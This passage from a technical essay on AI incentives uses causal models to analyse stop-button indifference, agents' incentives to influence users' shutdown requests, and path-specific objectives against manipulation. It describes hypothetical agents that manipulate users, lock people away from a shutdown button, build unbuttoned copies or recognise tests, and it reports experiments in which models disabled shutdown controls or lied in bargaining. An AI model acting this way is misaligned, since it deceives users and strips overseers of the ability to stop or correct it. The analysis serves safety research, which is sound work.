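For the chatbot that annoys its users, this is 1 rather than 9. Do-notation cannot express it directly, because after do(H = 1) the symbol H means the imposed value. Pearl calls this property "effectiveness" (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020, *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*).

If we use this average in the compensating term, the chatbot earns half of 9 plus half of 1, or 5, by annoying users. This equals E[R_N | do(H = 1)], so the chatbot no longer benefits from changing who asks. The note *Indifference utility functions* arrives at a similar term by giving the button a small chance of failing and compensating the agent with what it would earn after a failed press. But the penalty for running on still cancels out, so a chatbot with this objective would set up the copy.

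The SWIG also shows when the original term is harmless. If H and R_N(h = 1) are independent once the first action is fixed, conditioning on H = 1 gives the same average as setting H to 1. The independence fails when the chatbot annoys users, because the users' talkativeness affects both the request and the reward. Armstrong preferred to tie indifference to something like a quantum measurement, which the agent cannot influence and which shares no causes with its reward. Requests from people rarely meet both conditions.

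Taylor identifies two problems with causal indifference. Both arise because the request the user tries to make can differ from the one the agent receives.

One problem is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the episodes that count, the hidden device controls the button, so the agent acts as if the button had nothing to do with what people want. If someone offers the chatbot a bet, it might win 3 if the message it receives differs from the one the user tried to send, and lose 1 if they match. When the chatbot leaves users alone, half of them try to stop it. So under either imposed message, the bet is worth half of 3 minus half of 1, or +1, on average, and the chatbot accepts. In real use, the messages almost always match, so the chatbot loses 1 on nearly every bet.

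The other problem is that the agent has an incentive to prevent resistance. If the button fails, people may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. In the chatbot example, suppose that users whose stop message fails close the laptop at once, which reduces R_N to zero. Under do(H = 1), leaving users alone is worth only 3, because half of them close the laptop. Spending a minute talking everyone out of wanting to stop is worth 5, so causal indifference favours manipulation. Utility indifference favours leaving users alone, which is still worth 6, because users who never asked to stop have no failed message to react to.

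The user's own request still has effects here, so the graph needs separate variables for the attempt and the message, with an arrow from the attempt to the closed laptop. Writing do(H = 1) without saying which variable H stands for hides the difference between them.

### Four readings of "if the user had not asked"

Stuart Armstrong separates four readings of "if things had been different", which he calls causal, evidential, closest world and closest model. Suppose the chatbot has annoyed its users and one of them has asked it to stop. How long would the conversation have lasted if this user had not asked?

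| Reading | What the chatbot supposes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The same annoyed, brief user, with the request overridden | 1 |
| Evidential | An annoyed user who didn't ask, and so must be talkative | 9 |
| Closest world | A small change to the facts that could have led to no request, such as the chatbot not annoying this user | 2 |
| Closest model | What a chatbot would expect if it knew nothing about this user or the annoyance | 6 |

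Causal indifference uses the causal reading, and utility indifference uses the evidential one. To illustrate the difficulties of both, Armstrong imagines a trial in which a witness says that the accused was in a brawl, and the judge then tells a juror to assume that he was not. If the juror still takes it as given that the witness said this, only something like a conspiracy explains the remark, and a conspiracy would suggest that the accused is innocent. Similarly, if a chatbot supposes that nobody pressed the button but still takes as given the log entry recording the press, it may conclude that its logs are unreliable.

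A twin network avoids this difficulty because it treats the log entry as evidence about the actual copy only, and recomputes everything that follows from the request in the hypothetical copy. The evidential reading also has trouble with facts that came before the request. If the chatbot has already seen that the user is brief, it must find some odd reason why a brief, annoyed user didn't make the request.

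The closest-world reading allows some of the chatbot's observations to change too, but it requires a measure of distance between worlds. If a moment's distraction is a smaller change than not annoying the user, the answer is 1 minute rather than 2. The closest-model reading is for agents that know too much to revise their beliefs piece by piece. For example, a juror who has been the accused's friend for years might reason as an ordinary juror would. This reading requires a choice about what the agent should forget. None of the four formal languages specifies the distance measure or what to forget.

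Armstrong concludes that the right reading depends on the purpose of the question, which here is to set a compensation that doesn't reward the chatbot for annoying people. With compensation of 1 or 2 minutes for each user who asks, annoying users yields an average of 5 or 5.5 minutes, less than the 6 from leaving them alone. With compensation of 6 or 9 minutes, annoying them yields an average of 7.5 or 9.

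### A stop button that depends on what people want

A proposal from an online AI safety forum moves the intervention one step earlier, from the button to whether people try to press it. The agent maximises B(s) + V(f), where B is 1 if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down, and V is the agent's original objective. B(s) is the value of B if people try to press the button, and V(f) is the value of V if nobody does.

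Because the proposal changes the wish along with the attempt, nobody in the f case has a reason to resist, which removes Taylor's second problem. The agent also has reasons to keep the button working and to watch what people want, since it can infer from their behaviour which case it is in. Training would involve simulating people separately from the physical world and swapping in people who do or don't want to press the button. The author concedes that B covers only the original agent, which could still build another machine that pursues V and has no button.

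One critic objects that the agent might respond only to shutdown wishes that come from an intervention. It would then have no reason to frighten people into pressing the button, because a wish it caused itself doesn't count. But if its pursuit of V alarms people and they rush to the button, the agent has caused that wish too, so it ignores the wish and locks the doors to stop them.

The author replies that, under the consistency assumption, an intervention that makes people want to press the button changes nothing if they already want to press it. During training, an agent that had built a locked room around its button would meet simulated people who then tried to press it. The agent would score badly for keeping them out, whatever had made them want to press it.

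The critic answers that the agent could find out which case it is in by frightening people, because in the f case nobody reaches for the button even when frightened. Once in real use, a capable agent would also notice that people's wishes respond to its behaviour. That never happens in training, so what it learned there might not carry over. The author admits having underestimated this argument, but expects the agent to shut down soon after people try to stop it, before its situation differs much from training.

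Consistency supports the author's argument only if the agent treats an imposed wish and a natural one alike. If it can tell them apart, by provoking people or by recognising a test, it faces two versions of the same intervention. Training the agent with simulated people whose wishes respond to its behaviour would remove the difference, but the author rules this out because the agent could then gain by influencing what people want.

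## An agent with no incentive to influence the human

An agent can be indifferent to the shutdown request and still benefit from manipulating its user. A stricter aim is that the agent gain nothing through its effect on the user. Such an agent lacks what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as an "instrumental control incentive".

The term replaced a broader one, "intervention incentive", which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applied to any variable that an agent would benefit from setting. By that standard, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations has an intervention incentive on the mood its users are in when they arrive, although it cannot change that mood. The 2021 definition counts only variables that the agent's decision can affect.

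### Reward that passes through the request

Suppose a chatbot chooses its first action, D1, knowing nothing about the user, and always stops when asked. As before, 80% of users would ask it to stop if it didn't steer them, and steering works on half of all users. The chatbot's reward, R, is the length of the conversation in minutes, which is 10 if the user never asks it to stop and 2 if the user does. Steering uses up one minute, which doesn't count toward R.

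| First action | Users who ask | Average reward | Average reward with the requests the other action would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone | 80% | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Steer users | 40% | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The optimal policy is to steer. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected reward would be different had that variable taken the value it would have had under some other action, with everything else following the actual action. For the request, the condition is:

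E[R(H(D1 = 0))] ≠ E[R]

The left side is the average when the chatbot steers but the user makes whatever request they would have made if left alone. The left side is 2.6 minutes and the right side is 5.8, so the incentive exists, and the chatbot gains 3.2 minutes by preventing requests. In the full definition, both averages are conditional on what the agent observes before it acts, but this chatbot observes nothing.

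Written out, the left-hand side is:

E[R(D1 = 1, H(D1 = 0))] = Σ_h Σ_r r × P(R(D1 = 1, H = h) = r, H(D1 = 0) = h)

Like the nested claim about shutdown, this condition is cross-world, so every language except SWIGs can express it. Carey draws this kind of nested counterfactual as a twin network.

### The path criterion

Designers rarely have the numbers for such a calculation, but they may know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. The chatbot's diagram has the path D1 → H → R, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the request.

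The developer could remove the arrow from H to R by basing the reward on something else, such as the rating a user gives the first answer before deciding whether to go on. Suppose the chatbot steers users' requests by flattery, and flattering answers get a rating of 5 while plain ones get 4. D1 still affects both the request and the reward, but no path to the reward passes through the request. The chatbot gets a reward of 5 for flattering its users whatever they go on to ask, so it has no incentive to influence H.

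The proof that a missing path rules out the incentive has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, then in each episode the variable has the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from the variable to the reward, changing the variable does not change the reward in any episode. In both cases, the two sides of the condition are equal in every episode, so their averages are equal too. This argument needs no assumption about how outcomes in the two worlds pair up, even though the definition is cross-world.

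For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues build a model on any diagram that has the path. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is zero. An agent that chooses 1 earns 1, but it would earn 0 if the middle variable took the value it has when the agent chooses 0.

A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether there is one can depend on D2, the chatbot's later response to the request. If the chatbot ignored every request, conversations would last 10 minutes whether or not users made one. Its best policy would be to leave users alone, and it would have no incentive on the request. This is not reassuring, because the chatbot would leave users alone only because their requests couldn't stop it.

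The 2021 theorem covers a single decision, so the example fixes D2 in advance. Carey's extended version of the paper handles several decisions by treating all but one as chance events. If the resulting diagram lacks the path, no policy for the other decisions can create the incentive.

### What a missing arrow denies

This proof depends entirely on the missing arrows. In an SCM, a missing arrow from D1 to H means that no user's request ever depends on the steering. Experiments can show only that steering doesn't change the proportion of users who ask, which also happens when its effects on different users cancel out.

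Suppose half of a chatbot's users are suggestible and half are contrary. Conversations end at once when users ask, and steering now takes no time:

| | If left alone | If steered | Minutes if the user doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestible users | Ask | Don't ask | 10 |
| Contrary users | Don't ask | Ask | 4 |

Half of all users make a request whether or not the chatbot steers them. An analyst who randomises the steering and doesn't know about the two types of user will find no effect on requests, and may leave out the arrow from D1 to H. Steering raises the average reward from 2 to 5, which the analyst can explain with a direct arrow from D1 to R. The resulting diagram is consistent with all logged data and every experiment on D1, and under the path criterion it implies that the chatbot has no incentive to influence the request. But if the chatbot steered and users still made the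 requests they would have made without steering, the average reward would be 2 rather than 5, so the whole benefit of steering comes from changing which users make a request.

The criterion is valid only if a missing arrow means no effect on any individual. It can miss an incentive under Richardson and Robins's weaker, population-level reading of a missing arrow.

If both types stayed for 10 minutes, the average reward would be 5 with steering, without steering, and in the nested case. The chatbot would then have no incentive on the request, even though steering would reverse every user's decision. An incentive is a difference between averages, so effects on individuals can cancel out there too.

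The diagram also has to include the users' types, because a user's type affects both the request and the reward, and Everitt and colleagues assume that exogenous variables are independent. An analyst who left the types out and relied on cross-world independence would multiply 7 minutes, the average for users who don't ask, by 50%, the share of users who don't ask, and get a nested reward of 3.5 instead of 2.

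Everitt and colleagues point out that causal relationships often follow from how designers build an agent and its objective. A developer can read the program that calculates the reward and check that the request isn't among its inputs, but she can't inspect her users' minds in the same way. It is therefore safer to rely on a missing path from the human to the reward than on a missing path from the agent to the human. A path from the human to the reward can also be indirect. If users gave their ratings at the end of the conversation, a user whose request the chatbot had obeyed might give a higher rating, and the request would again affect the reward.

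### Two diagrams that fit the same data

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that produce identical distributions under every policy but differ on the incentive. Carey supplies equations, which fit a chatbot whose steering always works. Users ask if left alone and never ask if steered, so H = D1. The reward is one of these:

- R = H + D1, with an arrow from the request to the reward
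- R = 2 × D1, without one

In both models, the chatbot earns 2 by steering and 0 otherwise. The two models would produce the same data whether a developer trained the chatbot to steer always, never or at random. But if a steered user made the request they would have made without steering, the reward would fall to 1 in the first model and stay at 2 in the second, so the chatbot has an incentive to influence the user only in the first. Both diagrams would count as causal in some older work on influence diagrams, where the arrows have to be right only about the effects of decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

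A tester can tell the two apart only by intervening on the request itself. She lets the chatbot steer, sends a request on the user's behalf, and checks whether the reward is 1 or 2. The same intervention shows the mistake in the diagram for suggestible and contrary users. When the tester sets H = 1 for everyone, the average conversation lasts 7 minutes with or without steering, so steering has no direct effect on the reward.

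Intervening on the request doesn't always show whether an agent has an incentive to influence it. No experiment on D1, H and S could distinguish the chatbots C1, C2 and C3, yet their incentives differ. Suppose each gets a reward of 1 if it keeps running. Steered users don't ask it to stop, so steering earns 1, while leaving users alone earns 0.5 on average. If the chatbot steered but restless users asked anyway, C1 would obey them all and average 0.5, C3 would obey half of them and average 0.75, and C2 would ignore them and still earn 1. C1 and C3 therefore have an incentive to influence the request, but C2 doesn't. All three diagrams contain the path, and the criterion correctly leaves open whether the incentive exists.

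Carey lists the dependence on cross-world quantities as a limitation of these concepts. This dependence matters little for ruling out an incentive, but measuring an incentive's strength requires either independence assumptions or, as he suggests, new definitions that are easier to test. The difficulty may be smaller than he implies, because he describes the incentive as involving the joint distribution of the actual and nested rewards, but the definition compares only their averages. The nested average belongs to layer 2.5, so a tester can measure it if they can show the user one action and feed another into the rest of the system.

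### Influence without an incentive

The chatbot rewarded for conversation time and the one rewarded for ratings both steer every user and reduce requests from 80% to 40%. Only the first has an incentive to reduce requests, while for the second the reduction is a side effect of flattery. Carey makes the same point about recommender systems: persuasive videos may be the ones a user would most like to click on anyway, in which case the system changes the user's preferences without gaining anything from the change.

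He therefore defines a separate "impact incentive". An agent has one if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from the value it would have had under a baseline policy, such as leaving users alone. The looser graphical criterion requires the decision to affect both the variable and the reward, but not necessarily along the same path. The flattering chatbot meets this criterion.

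Penalising the agent for changing the variable reduces the impact but creates an instrumental control incentive, because the variable now affects the agent's score. If the variable is users' opinions, the agent will try to hold them at the baseline, even against influences unrelated to the agent. Carey thinks this could be useful where outsiders are trying to radicalise users, but less useful where users might discover new interests for themselves.

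In one definition of intent that Carey analyses, an agent intends to influence the request if an action it rejected would have done at least as well with the requests that the chosen action produces. The first chatbot gets 5.8 by steering users. Leaving them alone would have earned it 6.8 with the requests that follow steering, so it intends to influence the requests. The flattering chatbot gets 5 and would have earned only 4 in the same comparison, so it doesn't. Unlike an incentive, intent depends on the agent's beliefs rather than the facts. A chatbot that wrongly believed requests lowered its ratings could intend to prevent them without having any incentive to.

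Influence can be measured without reference to reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict the state. If either of the two chatbots steered in half of its episodes, its action would carry about 0.12 bits about the request. For the suggestible and contrary users the figure would be zero, even though steering changes what each of them does. Carey's impact penalty could similarly apply to changes in each user or in the overall distribution. Penalising changes to each user requires knowing what that user would otherwise have thought. Comparing the overall distributions under two policies avoids this, and ordinary experiments can supply them, but effects that cancel out would go unpenalised.

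### From optimal agents to trained ones

Everitt and colleagues define incentives by what all optimal policies have in common, not by what a particular agent does. A trained agent may fail to exploit an incentive, or may influence its users out of habits from training that earn it no reward. When no causal path runs from the agent's decision through a variable to its reward, the proof holds for any policy, not just optimal ones. Even a badly trained agent then cannot gain reward through the variable, though it may still affect the variable.

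The verdict also depends on what we count as the agent, even when the machine and its behaviour stay the same. Carey considers a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward to expect from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the system as maximising reward, the next state of its environment lies on the path from action to reward, and the diagram admits an incentive to control that state. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, that part's effect on the next state is a side effect.

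MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the assumption of optimality. They measure how much better than chance we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. For the chatbot's first action, the prediction is:

P(D1 = d) ∝ exp(β × E[R | D1 = d])

With β = 0 the chatbot acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. The score is the average log probability of the chatbot's actual choices under the best-fitting β, minus their average log probability under a coin toss. A chatbot that always steers scores 0.69, one that steers in 80% of episodes scores 0.19, and one that steers in half of them scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal the decision cannot affect.

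A high score doesn't show which goal the agent has. With only two actions and nothing to observe, every goal that favours one action over the other gets the same score. The flattering chatbot scores 0.69 for pursuing high ratings and for pursuing few requests. It also scores 0.69 for pursuing low ratings, because the measure treats consistently doing badly as goal-directed too. To tell these goals apart, a tester would need situations in which the goals call for different actions.

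Recent experiments on language models change the incentive and observe the model's behavior. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling shutdown controls or taking credits from another team's budget. One comparison holds permission fixed and varies only whether the shortcut helps. Making the shortcut unhelpful amounts to removing the arrow from the shortcut to success.

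Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The effect of blocking fits the definition surprisingly well. If only completing the task counts, an optimal agent can do without the shortcut while the official procedure works, so there is no incentive on it. Once the procedure is blocked, every optimal policy needs the shortcut. But most of the 210 runs with the procedure blocked didn't use it, since only 86 runs in the whole experiment did. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes an action and not its cause.

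*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios whose targets were other models, scripted buyers or a simulated inbox. In a bargaining game, the models could claim a larger share by overstating how much they valued a resource, and lying carried a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 points. The penalty affected lying more than twice as much as instructions forbidding or permitting manipulation did. In a game about contributing to a common pool, where the incentive was only restated in words, the instructions had about three times as much effect as the incentive.

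Models also responded differently to the same penalties. The five reasoning models lied less as the penalty rose, but a Llama model, the only one that doesn't reason before answering, barely reacted. A model's behaviour in one task also didn't predict its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks and found an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

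## An agent trained not to profit from changing its user

If a designer can't remove the path from an agent's action through its user to its reward, she can train the agent as though that path did not exist. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for systems such as content recommenders, which can get more clicks by making their users' tastes more predictable. The agent gets no credit for reward it gains by changing users' tastes, so the designer doesn't have to specify which tastes users should have.

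### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the agent's environment into a robust state, S, and a delicate state, Z. A state is delicate if it is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs to reward, or designers may not trust their own ranking. Other examples are a market price that the law forbids the agent to influence and the mechanism that computes the reward. An agent that tampered with that mechanism could also escape the penalty for tampering.

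Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that undirected action is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but they see no comparable way to prove that it is stable.

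### Utility with the user held at a default

The path-specific objective compares a candidate action, a, with a default action, ā. The agent maximises the expected value of:

U(a, Z(ā))

This is the utility if the agent took action a and everything responded to a except the delicate state, which took the value it would have had, in the same episode, under ā. The calculation assumes that the agent follows its current policy in later steps. A recommender with this objective gets credit for clicks that come from suggesting something the user already likes, but not for clicks that come from changing what the user likes.

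In a causal influence diagram, the objective amounts to deleting the arrows into Z from the action and from any robust state that the action can affect. No path then leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. This result holds for the edited diagram that the agent optimises. In the real world, the agent's actions can still affect Z, so it may change its users as a side effect of pursuing something else.

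The objective is a nested counterfactual, like the chatbot's nested claim, so every language except SWIGs can express it.

### Choosing the default

To train the agent, the designer has to supply a value for Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- A policy baseline simulates how Z would evolve under some trusted policy, such as recommending at random. They consider this the most principled option, but it needs a good simulator.
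- A state baseline uses a rule, written by the designer, for how Z tends to evolve.
- A fixed state keeps Z at its current value, which is reasonable if Z changes little.

The supplied value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns. All three methods also start from the current state, so if the agent changed a user's tastes yesterday, today's default already includes the changed tastes.

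The choice of default can decide which action is best. Let Z = 1 if a user likes sensational news and Z = 0 otherwise. Under the candidate action, users click with probability 0.8 if Z = 1 and 0.4 if Z = 0. Under another action, they click with probability 0.5 regardless of Z. For now, suppose that a user's default taste gives no other information about whether they would click. If half of users would like sensational news under the default, the candidate action scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the agent chooses it. If only a fifth would, it scores 0.48, and the agent chooses the other action.

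The fixed state is the easiest default to use, but it is also the hardest to defend over long periods. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. They prefer baselines that estimate how a person would have changed without the system. But such an estimate is a claim about an unobserved world, which is the problem the fixed state avoids.

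### Ice cream and recommendations

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
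| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state default, so it values each plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging therefore doesn't make the short path worth anything to it, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. A designer who foresaw the problem could have set a penalty of 11 for barging. With that penalty applied, the ordinary agent's behavior scores −1 and the path-specific agent's still scores 1.

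Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short path. Its average score, including the penalty, was 0.9. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, since the agent responds to a changed situation that it had no reason to bring about. The flexibility is less appealing when the change is to a user's tastes, because an agent that accidentally made someone crave sensational news would go on to serve that craving.

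The second experiment used a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. A population of neural networks learned to predict clicks, and the best networks periodically replaced the worst. Ordinary scoring favoured networks that had cultivated loyal users with predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the scores used to select networks, calculating them with tastes held at one of the three defaults.

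Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, and they drifted faster when the system was accurate, because an accurate system shows people more of what they already like. Tastes in this simulation are therefore unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and removing the incentive to change them isn't enough to protect them. The experimenters also couldn't say how much drift would have been acceptable, because they had no view of what users' tastes should be.

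### What one step leaves open

In the sensational news example, the score of 0.6 depended on the assumption that a user's default taste gives no other information about whether they would click. This assumption is cross-world independence between the taste under ā and the click under a.

Suppose that experiments have established the three probabilities: 0.8 and 0.4 for clicks under the candidate action, and 0.5 for the taste under the default. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give the tightest bounds that follow from such figures without cross-world independence. For this example they are:

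- Lowest: max(0, 0.5 + 0.8 − 1) + max(0, 0.5 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.3
- Highest: min(0.5, 0.8) + min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.9

The table shows what kind of population each figure comes from. Each entry is the share of all users who would click under the candidate action while keeping their default taste.

| | Would like sensational news under the default (50% of users) | Would not (50% of users) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
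| Lowest | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Cross-world independence | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Highest | 50% | 40% | 90% |

In the lowest case, the 20% of users who wouldn't click even if they liked sensational news are all people who would like it under the default. So are the 40% who would click without liking it, so their willingness to do so makes no difference. In the highest case, everyone who would like it under the default would click, and the 40% who would click without liking it are all people who wouldn't like it under the default. The experiments therefore don't show whether the candidate action is better or worse than the one that earns 0.5.

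Farquhar and colleagues count the one-step objective as identifiable because they assume that the exogenous variables in their models are independent, which implies cross-world independence. Some researchers find it hard to imagine a realistic process in which the single-world assumptions hold but cross-world independence fails. Robins and colleagues answer with two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The first is a trial in which experimenters assign the drug at random and patients can visit a clinic that treats its side effects. In the second, people decide for themselves whether to take it, and there is no clinic.

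Some people accept treatment more readily than others. This trait affects only who gets treated at the clinic in the trial, and only who takes the drug in the other study, so it doesn't affect both the drug and the patient's eyesight in either setting. Yet it connects the choice a person would make outside the trial with the eyesight they would have if the clinic were available. Researchers who know only the setting, the drug and the eyesight can't detect this connection through any experiment on those three variables. The same problem could arise for a recommender if an open-minded user picks up tastes from random recommendations and also responds more to the candidate action.

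A tester could measure the one-step value directly by editing the record of the action, as with the traffic footage. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a version of that example with additional hidden causes. Ordinary data gave a range of values for the nested quantity, while data from edited footage narrowed the range to the true value, 0.686. This works when a program calculates the reward from a record of the action. It is much harder when the reward is clicks, because the same person sees the recommendation, acquires the taste and decides whether to click.

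### A state needed in two versions

When the agent's actions have effects over several steps, even cross-world independence between different variables is not enough. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains why with a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The problem is to find how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT.

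Pneumonia affects survival directly, so the answer requires knowing whether a patient would have pneumonia with AZT. Pneumonia also determines whether the patient takes antibiotics, so the answer requires knowing whether the same patient would have pneumonia without AZT. The corresponding question about painkillers doesn't have this difficulty, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so only the headaches the patient would have without AZT matter.

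Avin and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. Call a path open if it carries the effect of the new action all the way, and blocked if some arrow on it stays at its default. Experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if there is a variable R, other than the action itself, such that:

1. an open path leads from the action to R,
2. an open path leads from R to the outcome, and
3. a blocked path also leads from R to the outcome.

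They call R a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story. If no variable meets all three conditions, and the exogenous variables are independent, experiments can identify the effect. A misprint in Farquhar and colleagues' paper reverses the criterion, stating that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. The example that follows is correct.

That example is the robust state after the first action, S1. It has an open path directly to later rewards and a blocked path through its effect on later tastes. The objective therefore needs the values S1 would take under both the candidate action and the default in the same episode.

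Suppose that the candidate action recommends a lively news channel and the default recommends a channel at random. S1 is whether the user subscribes. By the next day, subscribers have acquired a taste for the topic and nobody else has. Users then click on a new video if they subscribe, because they get a notification, or if they have the taste. Of those with neither, half click. Experiments show that a third of users subscribe under the default and two thirds under the candidate action. Two populations fit these results:

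| Share of users | Population 1: default, candidate | Population 2: default, candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Subscribes, doesn't | Subscribes, subscribes |
| One third | Doesn't, subscribes | Doesn't, subscribes |
| One third | Doesn't, subscribes | Doesn't, doesn't |

The path-specific objective combines the subscription under the candidate action with the taste under the default. In the first population, every user has either the subscription or the taste, so all of them click. In the second, the last third have neither and only half of these click, so five sixths of all users (83%) click. Avin and colleagues use a pair of models with this structure to prove that no experiment can determine which value is correct.

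The objective now belongs to the third layer because it includes two versions of the subscription, and assuming independent exogenous variables doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can compute the objective in a simulator. But the result depends on how the program reuses random numbers, as it does when rerunning a saved chatbot, and real users may differ from simulated ones.

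### Drawing the taste at random

Two of the three ways of supplying a default, the policy baseline and the state baseline, already avoid the problem. They draw a taste at random from the distribution expected under the default, given the current state, rather than using the taste this user would have had. An agent trained this way maximises the expected value of U(a, G), where G is the random draw.

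Statisticians use the same substitution to study how treatments work. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) gives the example of two HIV treatments whose effects may differ partly because patients take one more regularly. The analyst assigns each patient a level of adherence drawn at random from similar patients on the other treatment, rather than the level that patient would have had on it.

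Because the draw is independent of everything else about the user, the calculation doesn't require cross-world independence or two versions of any variable. It needs only two SWIGs, one with the default action, which gives the distribution of tastes, and one that imposes both the candidate action and the taste. The one-step example now has the value 0.6 whichever population is real. In the subscription example, the chance that a user has neither the subscription nor the taste is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. Half of these users click, so both populations score 89%, compared with 100% and 83% when users keep their own default tastes.

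The substitute preserves non-manipulation in the sense that the agent still can't gain by shifting its users' tastes, since nothing it does affects the draw. But the objective no longer refers to a particular user. It measures what the action would earn if the person had the tastes of someone similar, rather than the tastes they would have had if left alone. An action can score 0.6 on this measure when real users with their own default tastes would click only 30% of the time.

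The loss is more serious for an auditor who wants to know how much an agent profits from changing its users. Miles proves that an effect calculated from random draws can be different from zero even if the treatment affects nobody through the variable in question. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) describes a simple counterexample, which carries over to a recommender with two kinds of user:

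- Half of users are settled. Their tastes are the same under either action. Half of them like the topic, and they click only if they like it.
- The other half are impressionable. The candidate action gives all of them the taste and the default gives it to none, but half of them click whatever they like.

No user clicks because of a changed taste, so the agent's profit from changing tastes is zero. But 75% of users have the taste under the candidate action, and only 25% have it under the default. If the auditor draws tastes at random from the candidate action's distribution, 62.5% of users would click on the candidate recommendation, compared with 37.5% if she draws from the default's. She would wrongly report that manipulation raises the click rate by 25 percentage points. She can avoid this error if she can tell the two kinds of user apart and draw tastes separately for each.

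For effects over several steps, statisticians have tried a more limited substitution, keeping one version of the intermediate state and replacing the other with a random draw, its "recanting twin". The resulting effect along a path is zero whenever the path affects nobody, so it would not raise this false alarm, but its size is less trustworthy. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the twin version of the effect with the original in 320 simulated settings, divided into four scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the sign of the effect differed between the two versions in 5% to 43% of cases, and the path that mattered more differed in 15% to 56%.

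The rate of disagreement depended strongly on the unobservable correlation between the two versions of the intermediate state. The two measures always agree in some simple models, such as a linear one in which the intermediate state does not change the effect of the later variable. They also have the same sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction. An auditor could therefore take a non-zero result as evidence that the agent gains or loses through some users' tastes, but could not safely use it to compare two recommenders.

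### Splitting the action

Robins and colleagues prefer to change the action. Their example adapts an argument by Pearl about cigarettes. Smoking may cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure or in other ways. To isolate the other ways, Pearl uses a nested counterfactual, which is the rate of heart attacks smokers would have if their blood pressure were what it would have been had they not smoked. Suppose that nicotine is the only part of a cigarette that raises blood pressure, and that it causes heart attacks in no other way. Then this rate equals the rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, which a trial could measure once such cigarettes exist.

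Researchers call the effects of the two components "separable" when they can predict that trial's results from existing data on smokers and non-smokers. A SWIG can show the new intervention because nicotine and the other components are different variables, and each takes only one value.

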